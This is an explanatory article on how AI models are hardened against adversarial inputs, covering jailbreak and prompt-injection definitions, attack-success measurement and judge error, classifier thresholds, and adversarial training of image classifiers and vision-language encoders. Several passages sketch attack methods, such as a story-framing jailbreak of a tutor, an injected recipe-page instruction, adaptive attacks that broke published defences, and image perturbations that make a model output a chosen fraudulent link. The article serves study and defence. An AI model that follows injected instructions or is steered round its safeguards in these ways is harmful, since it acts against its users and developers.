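# Adversarial training and content-safety filtering: how AI models are hardened against adversarial inputs

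## Adversarial inputs, the two kinds of defence, and how they are measured

An adversarial input is an input built to make an AI model fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the earliest work to 1988 and notes that researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks, the family of models behind modern image recognition and language models. Developers now harden their models mainly by training them on attacks and by running filters for harmful inputs and outputs.

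The classic target is an image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An attacker can make it return "cat" instead by shifting the colour of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Visible changes, such as a few black and white stickers on a road sign, can also cause a classifier to return the wrong label.

Language models are open to a different kind of attack because their developers train them to decline some requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help it was meant to withhold. Suppose a school sets up a homework tutor that may give hints but never final answers. A pupil who gets the answer by asking for a story about a character solving the same exercise has jailbroken the tutor. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines this formally.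 The attacker applies a transformation T to a request P that the model would normally refuse, and the attack succeeds if the response to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. The response is judged against P because T may have disguised the request beyond recognition. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer.

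In a prompt injection, text or images make a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page that contains a line telling AI systems to praise a certain brand of flour, and the summary praises the flour. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which an outsider acts against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user acts against the model's designer. Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent that can send email or delete files on the user's behalf.

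### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker can therefore calculate how each small change to the input would change the output, and use those calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access.

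Customers of a model that runs on a company's servers can usually mount only a black-box attack, sending queries and studying what comes back. Nasr and colleagues distinguish services that return probability scores with each answer from those that return only the finished text. With scores, an attacker can see when a failed attempt came close. A black-box attacker can also build an attack on another model and try it on the target, since attacks often transfer between models. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for instance its design but not its weights.

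Few people attacking a commercial model have white-box access to it. Researchers still assume this access in tests because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model, but this is a separate problem from adversarial inputs, and Xu and colleagues exclude it from their study of jailbreaks.

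### Training the model and filtering around it

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks found against it, so that it behaves correctly on them. The developer generates attacks, pairs each with the right response, trains on the pairs, and repeats this as the model changes. The right response is the true label for an image, while for a language model it may be a refusal, or carrying on with the user's task and ignoring any injected instruction. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem: training minimises the error that the strongest permitted attack can cause.

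A safety classifier is a model or component that judges whether a prompt, response or conversation is harmful, so that the developer can block it or escalate it for closer review. Some classifiers are themselves language models, and a guard model is one released separately for anyone to run alongside their own system. A linear probe is a very small classifier that needs much less compute. It uses the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text.

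Xu and colleagues observe that retraining a model requires computing power, expertise and good data up front but adds very little computation to each later query. The developer must retrain every new model. Defences that work while the model is running avoid retraining but often add computation to each request. An attacker can also try to fool a filter's classifier, since it is a model too. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is hard.

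Model-level hardening consists of changes to the model's weights plus the classifiers that read its prompts, outputs or activations. Developers also verify who holds an account and limit what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it makes a payment. These measures reduce the number of potential attackers or the damage from a successful attack, but they do not make the model or its classifiers harder to fool. Usage of the term "model-level" varies. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report from an AI governance research organisation, uses it only for data filtering and post-training, and groups monitoring with access control at the deployment level.

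### Accuracy with and without an attack

The basic measures for an image classifier are clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input or to the model's internal representation of it. An input x with true label y counts towards robust accuracy if the model still returns y for x + δ, where δ is the change the attack finds, of size at most ε.

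Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 4,000 of those 9,000. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 44% if the tester counts only the images that the model originally labelled correctly. The attack success rate therefore does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. A stronger attack within the same budget may find a harmful change that a weaker one missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness. A larger ε lowers robust accuracy further. Improving robust accuracy usually reduces clean accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between the two and recommend that researchers plot new defences on both axes. A defence that improves one figure but worsens the other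 is not clearly better than its predecessor.

### What counts as a successful attack

Language models rarely have a single correct answer to check against, so most of the evidence about them comes as attack success rates. Someone has to decide whether each response really gave the forbidden help, and that someone is often another AI model, known as a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how far a judge's mistakes can distort the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

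TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because its errors fall differently, it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

The distortion can be proportionally much worse for a well-hardened model. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures would report about 5.9%, of which about 5 percentage points would be miscounted failures. The choice of test requests also affects the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, and found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them.

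A useful figure is reported with its denominator and the defences that were switched on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment for its browser agent and reported successes as a percentage of all attacks. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model on its own and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. Lower is better on this scale, but according to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported prompt-injection results for GPT-5.5 as a robustness score, where higher is better.

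### One attempt or many

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The same attack against the same model can therefore have a reported success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the tester counts per attempt or per target, so per-attempt and at-least-once figures are not comparable.

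Published research has made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each request with its own method and kept the most promising one, but drew only one response with the rival. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best published jailbreak in the study they were re-examining had scored 88% on that model, but with a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

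Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula cannot convert one kind of figure into the other either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have produced 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The most likely explanation is that some targets are easy to breach while others resist almost everything, so later attempts are mostly made against the resistant ones. Calculating backwards from the 63% would give a rate of 1% per attempt, about a fifth of the measured rate.

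The setting can affect an attack's chance of success more than the number of attempts does. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

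A rate of zero needs the same care. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an email agent running on Opus 4.6 that had resisted 6,000 attempts, and warned that this did not guarantee it would resist the next attacker. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An attacker who can automate the attempts may find those odds acceptable.

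### False positives and the classifier's threshold

A defence that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures mean little without a count of the harmless requests that the defence rejects. False positives and over-refusals are counted separately. A false positive is a harmless input that a safety classifier flags; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the term as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". An over-refusal is a harmless request that the model itself refuses. Users may not be able to tell the two apart, but developers have to, because they usually fix over-refusal with more training and can reduce false positives by adjusting the classifier.

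Part of that adjustment is choosing a threshold. A classifier typically scores each input for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks or escalates inputs that score above the threshold. For example, if a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks, a classifier with a low threshold might catch 950 attacks but also flag 1% of the harmless requests, or 10,000. Raising the threshold might cut these false positives to 0.1%, or 1,000 requests, but the classifier would then catch only 800 attacks and miss 200 instead of 50. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

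The example also shows that a low false-positive rate can still produce many mistaken flags. At the higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, but more than half of its flags are mistaken because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

Attackers try to push a harmful request's score below the threshold, which gives developers a reason to set the threshold lower than ordinary traffic would suggest. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 because the model's cybersecurity capabilities had grown, accepting that the wider safety margin would block some benign uses.

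### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to run it against a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Such a static test is repeatable and lets a developer check that old weaknesses have not returned. However, it overstates robustness, because the attacks were not designed to beat the new defence and the developer may have trained on the same attacks or similar ones. Held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing, solve the second problem. But they are still not tailored to the defence, whereas real attackers revise attempts that fail.

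An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues recount that for years researchers published defences for image classifiers that they had tested against weak attackers, and others then broke them with stronger attacks. Specialists in image classifiers learned from this to insist on adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers had forgotten the lesson. In October 2025 they reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the researchers who developed most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

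That result sets a demanding standard, since Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and ask whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. That effort matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical finding that if a model gives a behaviour any non-zero probability, some prompt will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer cannot rule it out. They still see value in adversarial testing before release, because blocking the easier attacks can raise the effort required beyond what many attackers are able or willing to make.

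## Image classifiers: adversarial training on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high, in ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Models train on 50,000 of the photographs and are tested on the other 10,000. Researchers have long used CIFAR-10 to develop adversarial training, partly because small images require less computation and partly because the attacker's budget is easy to state. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and in the usual test the attacker may change each value by at most 8, a budget written as ε = 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a network with ordinary training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under this budget.

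### The min-max objective

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. Let θ stand for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on an image x whose true label is y. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E denotes the average over images. This expression ignores the images that lie close to x. A network can therefore do very well by this measure and still mislabel a copy of x that differs by a few colour levels.

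Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the objective so that the attacker moves first. They begin by fixing a set S of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10 this is every change δ that alters no colour value by more than ε. They then replace the loss on x with the worst loss that any change in S can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

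The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks, whereas this objective covers a whole class of them. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given image, no permitted change will make the network mislabel it, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. Researchers have since applied the same objective to the image encoders inside chat models and, by letting the set S contain changes to embeddings instead of pixels, to language models.

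Training alternates between the two halves. For each batch of images, the training program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the worst δ. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. Adjusting the weights also changes which δ is worst, so it is not obvious that this should work. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, which implies that for smooth functions a small step that reduces the loss at the worst δ also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The evidence that the method still works comes from experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

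### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues search for the worst δ with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
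4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, one update is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. The update uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. (The method climbs the loss, but the name is still accurate, because it descends on the negative of the loss.)

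For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, three colour values might be 120, 64 and 200 in the original image and 123, 57 and 201 after the random start. If the gradient is positive for the first and third values and negative for the second, the step changes them to 125, 55 and 203. The second value must stay between 56 and 72, so the projection returns it to 56, and the next update starts from 125, 56 and 203. The attack does this for all 3,072 colour values at once.

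No method is guaranteed to find the maximum loss, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak that this kind of search would miss.

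Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, mainly because of PGD. An ordinary training step runs the images through the network once, then works backwards once to find how to adjust the weights. Each PGD update needs its own forward and backward pass before the weights change. Researchers now commonly use ten updates, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a training step then takes nine times as much computation. The multiple can be below eleven, the total number of forward and backward pairs, because the attack needs gradients only for the image, not the weights.

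Robust classification also needs a larger network, because a boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the right side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the team made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

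### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Mądry and colleagues trained this wider network with seven PGD updates of size 2. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy under white-box attacks was 56.1% for a single step, 50.0% for seven steps of PGD and 45.8% for twenty. Mądry and colleagues called these results "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy was higher, at 86.0%, under a black-box attack, in which the attacker had to build the altered images on an ordinarily trained copy of the network.

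Robust accuracy depends so much on the attack that defences need to be compared under the same one. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four white-box and black-box attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Like any static test, AutoAttack can overstate robustness. To limit this, RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation on each input. Defences without these properties often make gradients harder to follow without making the classifier more robust. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks and publish the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

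*MeanSparse* (2024), one of the leading entries, is an add-on for a network that has already had adversarial training. It blocks small variations in the network's internal features around their average values, on the reasoning that an attacker can exploit these variations while the classifier hardly needs them. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that worked around the blocking step reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the figure without the add-on.

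In April 2026 Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the top ten entries all dated from 2023 or 2024. But the leaderboard is incomplete. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer, unlike the convolutional networks at the top of the list. The table also includes TRADES, a modified form of adversarial training that Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019).

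| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| *MeanSparse* | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues (not on the leaderboard) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

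Much of the improvement after TRADES came from data. Robust accuracy on the leaderboard reached 59.53% in 2019 with a model that learned from additional unlabelled photographs, and 65.87% in 2020 with a larger network and extra data. Researchers then used image generators to make training data. A 2023 entry used 50 million synthetic images to reach 70.69%, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

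### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether still more data and computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of differing quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

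Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

When the synthetic images are good, the fitted formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, which means the previous record holder's network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same training compute on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and showing it more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, and the smaller network also needs much less compute to run. Correct predictions like this are good evidence for the formula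 within the range of the experiments.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and then leveling off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record-setting network took just over 10^21 operations, so the forecast extends the curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. It also assumes the training method stays the same. Wu and colleagues' transformer suggests a different design can still bring gains, although they also trained it for five times as many passes as their baseline.

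To investigate the 90% ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that AutoAttack had made the best network mislabel, and showed the altered versions to three people and to GPT-4. Assuming that the people and GPT-4 would have correctly labelled the other 7,371 images, the people's average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the object in the label. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

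Changing each colour value by up to 8 levels usually leaves a picture looking the same, but an attack on a robust network sometimes changes what the picture shows, and the classifier is then marked wrong for giving the answer a person would give. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. The study was small, and its three human participants were all members of the research team. The images were also designed to fool the network, so the human accuracy of 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, but it is consistent with some of the remaining errors coming from the test itself.

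### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that such a loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple problem they constructed.

In their problem, each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and a large number d of weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and is otherwise its opposite. Each weak feature is random noise with a slight tilt η towards the right label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging thousands of them cancels out the noise, and the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

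An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η turns each weak feature's slight correlation with the right label into an equal correlation with the wrong one. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in any single feature, yet the average of the weak features now gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is much too large for this attack to reverse, so a classifier that relies only on it is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

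The theorem concerns every classifier between these extremes. If a classifier has a clean error rate of δ (which here no longer stands for a perturbation), its robust accuracy is at most

δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. In 5% of unattacked cases, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all cases can err on at most a fifth of these, so when the two kinds of feature disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. When the attacker reverses the weak features, the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right look exactly like these disagreements. The classifier still follows the weak features, which are now wrong, so it is right in at most a fifth of these cases, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. If a clean error of 4% is allowed, the bound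 rises to 76%.

More data cannot help in this problem, because the trade-off remains even when the exact distribution is known. The same may not hold for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With the full training sets, it reduced clean accuracy.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in the way the theory requires. They measured the distance between each CIFAR-10 image and the nearest image from another class, where distance means the largest difference in any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between test and training images. The attacker may change each colour value by at most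 0.031. They also proved that if two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. The classifier in the proof gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label does not change.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it, because constructing it requires knowing every possible image in each class. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods. The networks they tested performed much better on their training images than on new ones, and in some cases their output changed too sharply between nearby images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy for some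 methods.

Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images weaken this reply somewhat. Existing photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart, but an attack can apparently produce an image that people see as the wrong animal without bringing it close to any other photograph in the dataset. For such images, a person's label and the benchmark's label cannot both be right. But the invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, so they cannot account for most of the gap between 73.71% and 100%.

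Results with synthetic data support Yang and colleagues' view that training is a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images but kept the network and the number of training passes the same. With the original CIFAR-10 images alone, clean accuracy was 77.16% and accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With nine generated images for every real one, both rose, to 94.40% and 73.77%. The network was a vision transformer, a type that overfits small datasets badly, so the gain would probably be smaller for other networks.

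Wu and colleagues' best model has higher clean accuracy than the ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard, 95.76% against 94.78%. This does not prove that the trade-off has disappeared, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without the synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues also put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. A fair test would use the same network and data for both kinds of training.

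### TRADES: an adjustable trade-off

Whatever its cause, developers have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES so that they can set this directly. They start by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can change their predicted label. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

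An extreme example shows how the two parts can conflict. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the pattern exactly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always make it give the wrong label. If the classifier instead gives every point the same label, it is wrong half the time, but an attack cannot increase its error.

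TRADES accordingly trains on a loss with two terms:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output for the original image and x′ is any image within the budget. The first term rewards the right label on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and the altered image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The number 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. Mądry and colleagues' objective has no such setting, since it trains on the altered images alone.

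The attack in TRADES differs slightly from the earlier one in that PGD looks for the image whose output differs most from the original's, without using the true label. The second term can therefore use unlabelled images. Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both trained with TRADES.

Zhang and colleagues tested different values of 1/λ on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network and a 20-step PGD attack. At 1/λ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy was 26.53%. At 1, they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. At higher values, the network loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8, whereas moving from 4 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, a much easier task, robust accuracy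 rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

### Training on a weak attack

Since PGD accounts for most of the cost, an obvious saving is to replace it with a single step. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, calculates the gradient once and moves every colour value by the whole budget:

x + ε · sign(∇L).

A training step then takes perhaps twice as much computation as usual instead of nine times as much. The method assumes that the slope of the loss at the original image holds out to the edge of the budget. This is often close to true for a small ε but less so for a large one.

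Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks trained on FGSM at larger budgets could learn to handle the limited range of altered images it produces but have no robustness to PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can appear abruptly partway through training, when accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. A developer who tested only with the attack used in training would miss the failure.

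Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10. When they trained a network on single-step attacks at ε = 8/255, its accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack collapsed during training. The collapse began as the size of the gradient rose.

Mehouachi and Jabari trace the problem to gradients that depend on only a few colour values. To measure this, they square the sum of the gradient's absolute values and divide by the sum of its squares. The result is 3,072 if all 3,072 values matter equally, and 30 if only 30 matter, all equally. FGSM moves almost every value by the full amount, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. Their remedy makes the single step follow the relative sizes of the gradient's entries more closely when the gradient is concentrated in a few values. They report competitive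 robustness without added noise or extra penalty terms.

A simpler remedy is to start the single step from a random point, as PGD does. A 2020 leaderboard entry that uses this method has 43.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, and took a fraction of the compute to train. Mehouachi and Jabari note that random starts become less effective as the allowed perturbation grows. Single-step training can therefore work, but confirming that it has worked requires testing the model with a stronger attack.

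### Perturbations that training did not cover

The min-max objective protects only against changes that belong to the set S, which an attacker can leave, for example, by exceeding the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at a range of budgets and found that accuracy at or below the training ε was as good as expected or better. For MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed the training ε. Some decline is unavoidable, because an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

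The standard budget limits the largest change to any colour value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Another common budget limits the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 attacks, with a budget of 0.5. Each budget allows some changes that exceed the other, so neither kind of training covers everything the other does. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, far over 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker could change a single colour value by 127 levels, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8.

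Protection against one type of perturbation carries over to others to varying degrees. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes large enough to confuse a person. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, ℓ2 training avoided catastrophic overfitting but gave only limited robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, ran ten RobustBench models through attacks under three norms and argues that testing with a single norm hides a model's worst failures. A model's leaderboard position under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore weak evidence about its security against an attacker who ignores that limit. Rotating or shifting an image, for example, can greatly change nearly every colour value while leaving the object obvious to a person.

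Adversarial training can also make networks less accurate in ordinary bad conditions such as fog. The project's documentation, reproduced on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinarily trained network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is very different from the small, independent shifts in colour that the networks had trained on. But adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the types of corruption in the same benchmark, which include noise and blur.

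## Vision-language models: adversarially trained image encoders

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and answers in text. An attacker who makes small changes to the image can get the model to describe something that isn't in it, or to output a sentence the attacker chose, such as an invitation to visit a fraudulent website. The victim may be a user who found the image online and asked the model about it. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to prevent these attacks, mostly by hardening the part of the model that processes images.

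### From pixels to text

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins a language model to CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. After training, matching images and texts have embeddings that point in similar directions. CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match.

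LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. An image passes through the model in three steps:

1. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and produces a vector, again a list of numbers, for each one.
2. A small network called the projection layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads the converted vectors along with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

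The language model receives the image as vectors from the encoder, not as pixels. If a small change to the image produces the vectors of a different scene, the language model will describe that scene, even if a person can clearly see the real one. A white-box attacker can again use projected gradient descent, this time to change the probabilities of the words in the answer instead of the probability of a label. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of a correct answer, and a targeted attack raises the probability of a chosen sentence. The attacker can usually change each colour value by at most 2/255 or 4/255, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but a 336 × 336 image has about 110 times as many values to change as a CIFAR-10 image.

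Vision-language models are vulnerable mainly through their image encoders. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered images to attack OpenFlamingo, then showed them to LLaVA, which also uses CLIP but has a different language model. LLaVA scored 115.5 on ordinary images and 25.5 on the altered ones on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the encoder's gradients, and finds that current models are still vulnerable to such image changes.

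### TeCoA: fine-tuning on labelled images

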